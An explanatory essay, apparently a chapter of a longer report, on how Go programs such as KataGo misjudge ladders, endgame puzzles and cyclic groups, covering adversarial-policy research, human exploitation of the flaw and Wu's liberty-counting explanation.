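The channel barely changed when Du moved a stone so that there was no ladder, so other parts of the network must detect whether a ladder exists. Du used only two starting lengths because the network judged both shorter and longer ladders much less accurately. Du explains the errors on longer ladders by their rarity in the training games, since players almost never play ladders out. This fits Facebook AI's guess about length better than the idea that the network had learned the general pattern.

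Ladders also stood out in a study of two other networks, though it reveals less about how networks judge them. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) trained simple classifiers to detect cuts, eyes, walls and ladders from the internal values of ELF OpenGo and of a weaker network that imitated human games. A classifier's score was the chance that it ranks a random example with the pattern above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores averaged 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo, but ladders had by far the lowest score in both.

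Tomlin and colleagues labelled a point as a ladder move if it was a group's only liberty and playing there would give the group exactly two liberties, whether or not the ladder would work. Their study therefore shows that ladders are relatively hard to find in the networks' internal values, but not how well the networks predict the way a ladder ends.

### KataGo's ladder input

KataGo went back to the 2016 approach, in which an ordinary routine reads the ladders in a position and passes the results to the network along with the stones. Of the four planes Wu lists for this, three mark the stones that a ladder can capture now, or could have captured one or two turns earlier, and the fourth marks the moves that catch enemy stones in a ladder. *Combining tactical search and deep learning in the game of Go* describes a similar routine, used in the program Golois, that searches for the capturing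 moves directly.

Giving the network a conventional routine's ladder results as input removes most of the difficulty. The routine can follow a single forced line for 40 moves with very little computation, whether or not the line was common in training. The network receives the results for every position the search evaluates, so it can also judge ladders that come up deep in the tree. Wu measured the benefit of the ladder inputs only together with the other Go-specific inputs and two small rules for ending games. Without any of these, KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength.

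*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which draws on discussions with Wu, describes the ladder problem as solved in KataGo. It also explains that the remedy can't work for a flaw nobody knows about, or for one where an exact routine would be too hard to write. Ladders were an unusually easy case, since every Go player could recognise the mistake and programmers already knew how to compute the right answer. By contrast, the same team learned of the weakness with cyclic groups only after training a program that exploited it.

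## How badly do Go programs misjudge unusual positions that no opponent designed?

The ladder mistakes came up without anyone trying to cause them. If Go programs went wrong only when someone set out to fool them, their failures would be poor evidence about research, because a scientist choosing a direction has no opponent looking for weak points in their judgment. Researchers have also tested programs on an eighteenth-century problem, endgame puzzles from a mathematics book and corner positions from a problem dictionary, all composed to challenge human readers before strong Go programs existed.

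### The hardest Go problem

Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, the strongest recognised player in Japan, compiled the Igo Hatsuyoron, a collection of Go problems, in 1713. Many players consider problem 120 in the collection the hardest ever composed. The board starts partly full, Black moves first, and the task is to find the result if both sides play perfectly. The solution involves huge trades, races between large groups in which a single liberty can decide the outcome, and early choices whose effects can appear up to 100 moves later. People have spent years on the problem and published books about it without settling the answer.

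Wu took up the problem in 2019 and described the work on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked. As far as Wu knew, every earlier program had almost completely failed at it, including the June 2019 version of KataGo, which was about as strong as ELF OpenGo. The programs missed many of the key moves because the shapes were so unusual, and the fights required more precision than their general knowledge could provide.

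Wu then trained the June version for another week on 28 GPUs. About 70% of the self-play games started from the problem, and the rest were ordinary games that maintained KataGo's normal strength. Progress was slow, and KataGo rediscovered the guzumi, one of the strangest moves in the human solution, only in the last few days.

By the end, KataGo responded to differences of a single liberty in the big fights and confirmed most of the surprising moves that people had found. It also suggested three new moves in the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points, but KataGo predicted that with the new moves White would win by 2, or at least by 1. Early human analysis seemed to support the new moves, though Wu left open whether the solution was correct. In a few lines, the network's estimates were still much too confident, or not confident enough, compared with the result of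 playing the line out. In others, KataGo needed tens of thousands of search visits to settle on the right move.

The same network design could therefore learn most of what it had missed, which suggests that the training games were the main obstacle. But Wu gave it a lot of help. Five-sixths of the games from the problem, or about 58% of all the training games, began partway through a variation taken from human solutions or from KataGo's own preferred lines. Wu didn't tell KataGo which moves were good, but many of its games started where people already knew the important choices lay. Wu did not know whether KataGo would have got stuck if every game had begun from the original position. This kind of help isn't available for a research question that nobody has worked on.

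### Large fights and miscounted liberties

Wu also wrote that large fights and certain unusual shapes were known weaknesses of the programs in ordinary games, and that humans could sometimes outplay them there. A program can lose such a fight by miscounting the liberties of a very large group. A group of 50 stones can wind across half the board, with liberties scattered along it. The network has to combine information from all these places and count each empty point once, even if the point touches several of the group's stones. Wu's 2020 paper on KataGo lists inputs that mark stones with one, two or three liberties, so the network has to work out any larger number itself.

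Miscounting a group's liberties by one usually doesn't change who wins a capturing race. If one group has 15 liberties and the other has 8, a rough count is enough. But if each group has 12 liberties, none of them shared, the player to move wins. If that player's group really has 11, the other side wins, but only captures on the 22nd move. The players can also fill most of the liberties in any order, so the search can use up its visits on thousands of move orders that are effectively the same race. As with a long ladder, it will often have to rely on the value network's estimate partway through.

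Wu suspected these weaknesses came from general problems with this kind of training: the learned models weren't robust, and self-play didn't explore some strategies enough. Wu saw similar failings in AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2.

### KataGo against perfect endgame play

Nobody can compute the right answer to problem 120, but some endgames are simple enough to solve exactly. In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) compared KataGo's moves with those of a program that solves such endgames. The solver divides the unsettled part of the board into areas that don't affect each other, analyses each one and combines the results.

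Husna and Müller started with 22 puzzles from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so even the smallest mistake loses the game. They also used a version of each puzzle with the areas more clearly separated. For larger samples, they took positions from perfect games that began with nine of the puzzles and from reduced versions of another puzzle. The table gives the percentage of positions in which KataGo chose a correct move, averaged over five runs. The weak network has 6 blocks and the strong one has 18.

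| Test set | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Separated puzzles | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Reduced puzzle | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The two larger sets are easier, partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while the original puzzles have only one or two.

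Husna and Müller then had the strong network play whole games against the solver, with 500 visits per move. KataGo won every game that started from the reduced puzzle but only 90.8% of those from the perfect-game set, although it started from winning positions. This roughly matches its success rate per move, since a game requires several correct choices. Six choices at 98.3% each would preserve the win about 90% of the time.

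Longer searches did not reliably fix the mistakes. As Husna and Müller raised the limit from 100 visits to 102,400, the strong network's results improved at first and then got worse. In one puzzle, KataGo settled on a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. In another, White's only winning move was K1, and KataGo still didn't choose it after more than 200,000 visits. It gave White less than a 40% chance of winning whatever White played, and after 25,600 visits it searched a losing move almost exclusively.

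An estimate just under 40% is wrong about the winner, but not confidently so. The puzzle in which KataGo changed its answer comes closer to a confident misjudgment, because its estimates stayed high even for the losing moves. Most of the errors involved long corridors, narrow strips of unsettled territory whose values differ only slightly. KataGo often chose a simple capture worth a little less. Error rates should be much lower in ordinary endgames than on the puzzles, because half a point rarely decides a normal game in a position where only one move keeps it.

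### A rare capture pattern

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) reports errors that were far more confident. The researchers ran two solvers on 106 problems from a dictionary by Cho Chikun and closely examined seven of the 83 that both solved. The solvers prove whether a group lives, so their results provide an exact check on the estimates of the network that guides them.

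Three of the seven problems involve ishinoshita, or something very like it. In this pattern, a player lets the opponent capture several stones, then plays where those stones were to capture some of the opponent's. A group that looks dead can survive this way. In two of the three problems, the network badly misjudged who would win.

In the first of the two misjudged problems, Black can live, but after one move of the solution the network's value was 0.99 for White, equivalent to a 99.5% chance of winning. In a later position the value was −0.61 for Black, or about a 20% chance. Both values wrongly favour White. In the other problem, White can live by sacrificing three stones in the corner, but after White's correct first move the network gave Black a 99.5% chance of winning.

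Search eventually corrected both errors. In the second problem, it lowered the average value for Black from 0.99 to −0.95, a 2.5% chance of success. The basic solver examined 522,342 positions for the first problem and 251,137 for the second. A version that could reuse local patterns it had already solved needed 46,557 and 22,992. The solvers could search until they found a proof, and each problem occupied a limited part of the board, whereas a program in a normal game has to move when its time runs out.

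The network was small, with 5 blocks, and was trained on 2,946 problems from another book, so KataGo would not necessarily make the same errors. Because the researchers chose these problems for their uncommon patterns, the sample also gives no error rate. They suspected, but did not test, that ishinoshita was too rare in the training data. KataGo's progress on problem 120 makes this plausible.

### Adding meaningless stones

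In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from 99 games by professionals and strong programs and added one or two stones inside settled territory, where they should make no difference. They looked for positions where a program's estimate of the chance of winning became wrong by at least 50 percentage points, or where it chose a move that reduced the player's chance of winning by at least that much. They judged these errors using a 40-block KataGo network with 800 visits, which they gave the best move from the original position as a hint.

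In one case, Black could kill a large white group. When the board also had two meaningless stones on it, KataGo, searching with 50 visits, saved four black stones instead and let the white group live, a mistake that amateurs could see.

On 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, the method found a bad estimate by KataGo in every game when KataGo used no search, in 89% of games at 25 visits and in 58% at 50 visits. It found a bad move in every game both with no search and at 25 visits, and in 68% of games at 50 visits.

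These percentages count a game as a success for the method if it finds a single failure, and each game offered about 600,000 altered positions. The number of positions the method had to try is a better measure of how rare failures were. Without search, it ran KataGo on about 1,000 positions per game and always found a bad estimate. At 50 visits, it ran KataGo on about 76,000 positions per game and succeeded in 11 of the 19 games, or roughly once per 130,000 positions. Both numbers depend on the order in which the method tries positions, but they suggest that even a tiny search removed about 99% of the failures. KataGo had ten times as many visits per move in its games against the endgame solver.

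These positions are arguably unrealistic. Good players don't waste moves inside settled territory, and Lan and colleagues concede that they had no systematic way to steer a game into the positions they found. An automatic search for failures also resembles an opponent, even though it never plays a game, because it looks for positions that the program misjudges.

The experiment still helps show what a program's judgment depends on. A player who understands a fight doesn't neglect it because of a pointless stone on the other side of the board. Lan and colleagues found that the bad moves often came from relying too much on the opponent's last move. In normal games that move is usually a good guide to where to play next, so the network had learned a habit that fails when the last move is irrelevant. When the team averaged the policy network's output over two orderings of the recent moves, the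 method's success rate against the network without search fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two.

### Shin Jin-seo's win over KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reports that Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves and won the second by 4.5 points. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that he won the third by 11.5 points, taking the match 2–1. People had already beaten KataGo by building cyclic groups, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes Shin as the first human to defeat it.

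Shin had a two-stone handicap, which Lantz compares in *go lives* to one extra move at the start. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, puts its value at about 17 points. KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours of main time.

Shin began the second game with the Flying Dagger, a long and complicated corner sequence. 羊城晚报 reports that Shin chose it because it settles a large part of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), a Korean report in 서울신문, likewise credits Shin's success to taking territory and avoiding fights. These accounts suggest that the win may not have come from a blind spot, although Go players know that programs have misjudged some variations of the Flying Dagger.

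If the handicap was worth 17 points, KataGo made up about 12 of them in the second game and 5 or 6 in the third. These figures are crude, because a player who is ahead will often give up points for safety, but they still measure ordinary strength. KataGo outplayed Shin, but not by enough to overcome the handicap under that time limit. In a loss from a blind spot, KataGo would rate itself almost certain to win shortly before a large group died. The reports instead describe Shin protecting a lead he had from the first move. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, an unsigned article that gets the date of the second game wrong, quotes Shin as saying beating AI on even terms is impossible for now.

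### How often this happens in normal games

The tests on unusual positions can't show how often Go programs misjudge positions in normal games, because the researchers picked positions that were difficult or strange. Results against strong humans give a loose upper limit on how often blind spots lose games. AlphaGo Master, a version that came after the match with Lee Sedol, lost none of its 60 games against human champions. If blind spots had made it lose 5% of its games, it would have had less than a 5% chance of going unbeaten. At 2%, the chance would have been about 30%. The record therefore makes a rate above 5% unlikely but is consistent with a rate of 2%.

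That limit covers only errors that lose games. For an error to lose a game, an opponent has to notice it and exploit it correctly, perhaps over dozens of moves, before the program corrects itself. The value network could be badly wrong much more often without anyone seeing it in the results.

The error rate also depends on which positions come up, and professionals mostly play shapes that are common in self-play too. Someone who asks for judgments about new research directions is deliberately asking about unfamiliar cases, so a low error rate in normal games offers little reassurance.

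## How do cyclic groups beat KataGo?

Players knew about ladders and problem 120 before anyone tested programs on them. Researchers looked for unknown weaknesses by training a second Go program solely to beat KataGo. This program gets KataGo to build a cyclic group, a connected group of stones that forms a large ring. It then captures the ring while KataGo still rates itself almost certain to win.

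### Training against a fixed opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues described a first version of this work in 2022 in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* and gave the full results in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They call their program the adversary and its opponent, a KataGo network, the victim. The victim doesn't learn from these games. The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, it could also run the victim's network on any position, as anyone can with a downloaded program, but it had no access to the network's weights.

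The adversary starts from random weights, and its network has 6 blocks, compared with the victim's 40. It learns much as KataGo did, from its own searches and the results of its games, but it plays every game against the victim.

In self-play, a mistake that both copies of KataGo make doesn't show up in the training labels. In games against the adversary, KataGo may still overlook that a group is doomed, but the adversary can capture the group and win. The labels record that win, so the adversary's value network learns that such positions lead to wins against KataGo, whether or not they would against anyone else.

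The adversary also searches differently from an ordinary Go program, which searches as if its opponent chose moves the way it does. The adversary's search instead samples the victim's moves from the victim's own policy network. If that network gives a 95% probability to moves that ignore some threat, about 95% of the lines searched through that position continue with the threat ignored, so the search soon measures what the adversary gains.

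This model of the opponent is exact only if the victim plays without search. The adversary could instead run the victim's full search at each of these points, but that would multiply the computation by the victim's number of visits. The team mostly used the version without the victim's search and gave the adversary 600 visits per move.

A random network loses almost every game to a strong KataGo, so it has few wins to learn from. The team therefore started the adversary against early, weak versions and moved it to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it reached the strongest network, they increased that network's search in steps up to 131,072 visits per move and raised the win-rate threshold to 75%.

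DeepMind researchers had already tried a similar method. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) pointed out that once one player's strategy is fixed, beating it becomes an ordinary learning problem for the other player. They trained a program against their own copy of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. In chess, the program beat a version of the copy saved early in training but not later versions, and the team suspected that it never got a first win against those to learn from. In Go, it found a way to win however much the copy searched.

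A later version of that work reports a win rate of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. Wang's team estimated that AlphaZero at 800 visits was between a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman, so these results did not show whether a clearly superhuman program would lose in the same way.

### Winning by passing

The exploit that Timbers and colleagues described in 2020 depended on how computers score a finished game, as did the first one Wang's team found. Their adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo could capture them at any time. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Because the Tromp-Taylor rules count dead stones still on the board, KataGo gets no points for the territory around them and loses a game that human players would agree it had won easily.

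This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value network always put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo lost 247 of them. KataGo had trained under these rules, among others, and the team had switched off the options that make it pass as a human would, so these were confident misjudgments under the rules in force.

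These wins are still weak evidence about how well the network judges a position. KataGo correctly judged that the scattered stones were dead, but it made the mistake of passing before removing them. Searching with just 8 visits also prevented most of the losses, cutting the adversary's win rate to about 15%. The team patched KataGo so that it could pass only when all its remaining moves were inside its own safe territory. The patched version won all 1,000 test games against this adversary.

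### One game, step by step

The team trained a new adversary against the patched version, and this adversary learned to capture cyclic groups. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed its games. In a typical game, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

White, the adversary, opened badly, and before move 10 KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human in Black's place would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, White began to build the bait, a small group in a shape that normally counts as dead. Elsewhere White played close to the edges and let Black take the centre.

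Black's stones surrounded the bait and connected on the far side, forming a ring. From move 74, White used the supposedly dead stones and others to build a second wall outside the ring. This took more than 100 moves. The team suspects that KataGo left many of them unanswered because it was already strong in that area.

The ring now had white stones on both sides. Without two eyes, it could survive only by capturing some of those stones or connecting to another black group. Until White's move 189, Black could have saved it with a single move and kept a huge lead. The team thought that someone who had played Go for a few months might have found that move, but KataGo did not play it. After move 189 the ring could not be saved, although the game went on for another 109 moves.

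The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap, so one side or the other tends to win by a large margin. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows eight games against KataGo at ten million visits. The adversary won six of them, by between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

The adversary learned this plan gradually. Pelrine couldn't find a pattern in its wins from early in training. Later it attacked large groups of any shape that were short of liberties. KataGo would fill one of its own last two liberties to connect its stones and then lose the whole group. This mistake resembles the liberty miscounts in large fights that Wu had noticed, but the attack almost never worked when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. About halfway through training, cyclic groups became the usual target. The adversary began to win consistently against deeper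 search only near the end, when its traps took at least three moves to play out.

### The results

The table gives results for the strongest KataGo network of the time. The patch against early passing is off except where noted.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, patched | 1,048 | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096, patched | 1,052 | 1,007 | 95.7% |
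| 4,096 | 1,000 | 973 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 41 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 36 | 72% |

The team estimates that this network already plays better than any human at around 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so few people would play against KataGo at that setting.

More search helped KataGo, but the last two rows can't show whether ten million visits are better than one million. With 50 games, a 72% result is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%.

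The win rates also understate how often KataGo got into a lost position. Pelrine reviewed the nine games that the adversary lost to KataGo at a million visits and found that in five of them the adversary had reached a winning position, then made a mistake that let the ring escape. KataGo therefore got into a lost position in 46 of the 50 games. In four of another ten losses, against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let it escape. Some of these mistakes happened because the adversary's search models KataGo as a player that doesn't look ahead, and so predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended.

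Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games, because each game against deep search required a lot of computation. An earlier version with about half as much training won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. This was still a large effort. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals and amateurs studied with it, but as far as the team knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

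### KataGo's estimates during these games

In games the adversary wins, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In one randomly chosen game, however, the estimate jumped up and down during a ko fight between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss.

To measure this over many games, the team used a standard penalty for forecasts, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual winner. A 50% forecast gets a penalty of 0.69 whoever wins. Giving the eventual loser a 99% chance gets a penalty of 4.6, and 99.9% gets 6.9. In the games it lost, KataGo's average penalty at 4,096 visits was well above its level in self-play for most of the game, and came close to that level only 40 to 50 moves from the end. That is earlier than you might expect from "one move before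 the capture", probably because play often continues long after the ring is captured.

For much of the game, KataGo's 99% estimate is reasonable assuming correct play, since Black can still save the ring and win, but it is a terrible forecast of how KataGo will do against this opponent. The estimate becomes a confident misjudgment in the strict sense only after the last chance to save the ring, which came on average six to eight moves before the capture in the games the team sampled. AlphaGo's estimate against Lee Sedol also fell late, but only from 70%. With cyclic groups, people can work out that the ring is dead while KataGo's estimate is still near 99%.

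The adversary's value network is less confident in these games, and its estimates change much more slowly. It is far smaller and plays worse Go, so the difference must come largely from its training, which included many captures of such rings. It may sometimes misjudge rings too, and Pelrine thought this might explain some of its failures to capture.

### Amateurs beat the adversary

The adversary beats KataGo despite being a weak Go player, which suggests that KataGo has blind spots. A Go novice on the team beat the adversary by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. The team also let the public play it on the KGS server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ended up ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

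In those games the adversary's search still modelled its human opponents as KataGo, so it planned for replies that humans often don't make. The team doubts that an accurate model would have helped much, because even other versions of KataGo were often much harder for it to beat. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and more search brought no further benefit. This suggests that it doesn't win by reading further ahead than KataGo, since more search would then be expected to help.

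KataGo also handles many other kinds of strange play well. The team wrote simple programs that played around the edge of the board, in a spiral, at random, or by mirroring KataGo's moves. These programs won almost no games against the patched version, even when KataGo didn't search. The adversary wins only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, where it builds the rings. The failure is therefore much narrower than a general inability to handle unfamiliar games, which makes it harder to find by testing a program on randomly chosen odd positions.

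At one stage of training, the adversary's results improved against the strongest network but got worse against an early, weak one. Pelrine's explanation was that the weak network, like a human beginner, often defends unnecessarily when it is far ahead, and some of these moves happen to save the group. The strong network plays fewer wasted moves, so it depends more on judging correctly which groups are safe.

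### People learn the trick

Pelrine then studied the adversary's games and tried the attack without computer help. The LessWrong post *There Are (Probably) No Superhuman Go AIs* puts Pelrine at about amateur sixth dan, roughly comparable to an international master in chess. That is very strong, but well below the top professionals.

Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program built by someone outside the team and the strongest available on KGS at the time. Pelrine also won after giving it three, five and finally nine handicap stones. A human professional given nine extra stones at the start would almost never lose to anyone.

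The nine-stone game shows that the attack needs little precision. Pelrine had surrounded the program's ring by move 141, but the outer wall was full of holes, and the program could easily have made a living group or captured important stones. It did neither and resigned at move 227 after losing the ring. In one of the games without a handicap, the ring was beyond saving by move 189, but Pelrine didn't capture it until nearly 40 moves later.

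Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move. Other people later used the method against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and Fine Art, a strong Chinese program. This matters for the definition of a blind spot because Pelrine had learned a general description of the positions that KataGo misjudges and could steer new games towards them. If the adversary had found only a few exact move sequences that confused one network, a person could have copied them but couldn't have adapted them to new opponents and handicaps.

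### Other programs have the same weakness

The team also ran the adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs, and a novice-level player should practically never do so.

The low win rates are also a poor measure of how badly the two programs judge rings. The adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves, so it kept mispredicting its new opponents' replies, and it had never practised getting them to build a ring. Wu tested their judgment more directly by entering positions with cyclic groups by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program of the same type. All three misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did. The low win rates therefore seem to come mostly from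 the difficulty of reaching such positions against an opponent the adversary hadn't trained on.

The programs came from separate projects, but they share a general design and all learned through self-play. Their agreement rules out a bug peculiar to KataGo, but it doesn't show whether the design or the training data is responsible. Because they agree, comparing KataGo's evaluation with that of a second program of the same type would not have exposed the error.

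### Are these programs still superhuman?

The first version of the paper called the Go programs it attacked "professional-level", and the version with the cyclic attack calls them superhuman. Some readers disagreed, and the LessWrong post argued that there were probably no superhuman Go programs yet, because strong humans could beat the best ones. Its author wrote in the discussion that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and that where the knowledge came from doesn't affect the score. A chess player who beats Magnus Carlsen by using a computer beforehand to find a flaw in one of his openings has still beaten him.

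A critic in the same discussion replied that this went beyond ordinary preparation, because the team had used a sizeable fraction of KataGo's training computation to search for a flaw. The critic doubted that a human should get credit for beating Carlsen with a line found by querying a simulated Carlsen millions of times. The post's author answered that nobody can memorise millions of lines, so the computer has to provide a general idea that a person can apply in new positions, and that applying such ideas is most of what playing well means. The author also doubted that Carlsen had any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit.

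The critic's point is relevant to who deserves the credit, but it doesn't make KataGo's evaluations more accurate. The flaw existed before anyone searched for it, and Pelrine later exploited it without any computation.

Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in 2026, called KataGo "100% superhuman". Morse thinks it would lose to a perfect player by less than the value of one extra stone, about 14 points. Morse also thinks looking for its mistakes is as pointless as looking for a top professional's, because every player makes some and developers can train the program on any that people find.

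The comparison with a professional is not entirely fair, however. A human who lost a huge group this way would be on guard in the next game, and would be very unlikely to lose to the same trick in 14 games out of 15. A program with fixed weights will repeat the mistake as long as opponents keep setting the trap.

The people closest to the work now qualify the word "superhuman". *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, describes such systems as usually better than top professionals but worse than an amateur in some situations. Gleave told Scientific American, for *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, that the team had started saying "typically superhuman". Wu called strong programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

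Wu's version fits the evidence best. 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that Shin Jin-seo's handicap win in the second game of the 2026 match was the first by a professional over KataGo in an official game. About three years earlier, Pelrine, a far weaker player, had given an older KataGo nine stones and won. No single rating of KataGo's strength can explain both results, even allowing for the years of training in between. Shin faced KataGo at its normal strength, while Pelrine's games took place almost entirely in the one kind of position that a beginner would have judged better than KataGo did.

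## Why does the network misjudge cyclic groups?

A beginner can see that the ring is in danger by counting its liberties and comparing them with those of the white groups around it. Wu, KataGo's author, thinks the network gets this count wrong because of how it moves information across the board.

### Counting along a row and around a ring

Wu compares KataGo's convolutional network to a game of telephone, because information crosses the board from neighbour to neighbour. Such a network could naturally count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. If a stone with one liberty of its own receives a total of three from the east, it passes four on to the west. Totals travel the other way by the same rule, and each stone counts the group's liberties by adding all the totals it receives to its own liberties.

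Suppose a black group is a straight row of 16 stones with four liberties, one beside each of stones 1, 5, 9 and 13. Totals move one stone per step. Stone 1's total starts at one, for its own liberty, and rises to four as the other liberties are added after 4, 8 and 12 steps. It then stays at four, because the row has an end and nothing more can arrive. Every other stone also ends up with four. The count is also correct for groups that branch, because any link between two stones splits such a group into two separate parts, and the total crossing the link counts one part exactly once.

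Joining stone 16 to stone 1 turns the row into a ring with the same four liberties, and totals now reach stone 1 from both directions. After eight steps, stone 1's total includes the liberty beside stone 9 twice. After 16 steps, stone 1's own liberty comes back to it from both sides.

| Steps | Total at stone 1, row | Total at stone 1, ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 |
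| 12 | 4 | 7 |
| 16 | 4 | 9 |
| 80 | 4 | 41 |

A network with 40 blocks of two layers each can take up to 80 steps. It doesn't have to use them all for counting, and each layer learns its own version of the rule, so a real network wouldn't produce exactly these numbers. But stopping early doesn't help, because the row needs 12 steps to reach the right answer, and by then the total for the ring is already seven.

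If the ring is racing a white group with six liberties, Black is two liberties behind. If Black miscounted the ring's liberties as nine, it would think it was three ahead and see no reason to defend.

To count correctly, the network would have to track where each liberty came from, or which part of the ring a total had already covered. Wu expects this to be harder to learn and to use more of the network's capacity. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should cause no problem, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and it appears in nearly every game.

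Wu, writing as lightvector, had described the idea more simply in an earlier post in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. The network in effect starts anywhere on the group and counts liberties or eyes in every direction until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so if the network counts eyes this way, a ring with one eye could look as if it had two and so seem permanently safe.

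KataGo's inputs give exact liberty counts only up to three, so they would contradict the inflated total only when the ring was nearly captured. This may partly explain why KataGo's estimate collapses so late.

### Breaking the ring

The main evidence for Wu's explanation comes from edited positions. Wu took positions that KataGo misjudged and broke the ring with a crosscut, a square of four stones in which each colour holds two opposite corners. Neither colour connects through a crosscut, so the black group no longer joined up with itself, but the white stones inside still couldn't get out. KataGo then evaluated the position correctly. This held whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group.

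Wu gave this evidence in reply to the LessWrong post on superhuman Go programs. The post's author doubted that miscounting could fully explain the misjudgments, because KataGo can solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu answered that this supports the theory, since KataGo succeeds when there is no large ring and fails when there is one.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the paper that presented the attack, reports the same result with its own positions. Swapping the colours of a few stones on a constructed board completes or breaks the ring but leaves the score, the liberty counts, the best moves and the fate of every group unchanged. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

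These edits show that the ring triggers the error, but not that the network is miscounting liberties. Any rule that works by following connected stones might fail on a ring. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a later podcast interview, Wu suggests another rule that could fail. Players usually treat an eye as false, meaning it won't keep the group alive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. On a ring, two eyes that fail this test can both be real, a shape called the two-headed dragon.

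That rule can't explain the attack by itself, because it would make a living ring look dead. The adversary wins when KataGo treats a doomed ring as safe, which is the error that repeated counting would cause.

Wu put the chance at over 70% that convolutional networks and scarce data are the main reasons for the failure, even if the explanation is wrong about the details of the counting. In the interview, Wu says people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

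KataGo's counting may also not be purely local, because its network isn't limited to passing information between neighbouring points. Wu added a way for it to combine information from the whole board within a single layer, which helps it judge who is ahead or whether a ko threat exists in a far corner. But a summary of the whole board doesn't easily separate one group's liberties from another's, so the network may still have to count along the stones.

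### Why training leaves the error in place

Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years and usually makes the Go news. Even when such a ring occurs, the wrong method often gives the right answer, because many rings do have enough liberties or eyes to live.

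Training puts little pressure on the network to fix such a rare error. It scores forecasts with the same logarithmic penalty that the attack team used to score KataGo's, so a 99% forecast for the eventual loser receives a penalty of about 4.6 nats (the unit for this penalty). If this happens at one position in 1,000, it adds 0.0046 nats to the average. Completely fixing the network's misjudgment of rings would therefore lower the average penalty about as much as raising the probability it gives the eventual winner from 80% to 80.4% in all other positions.

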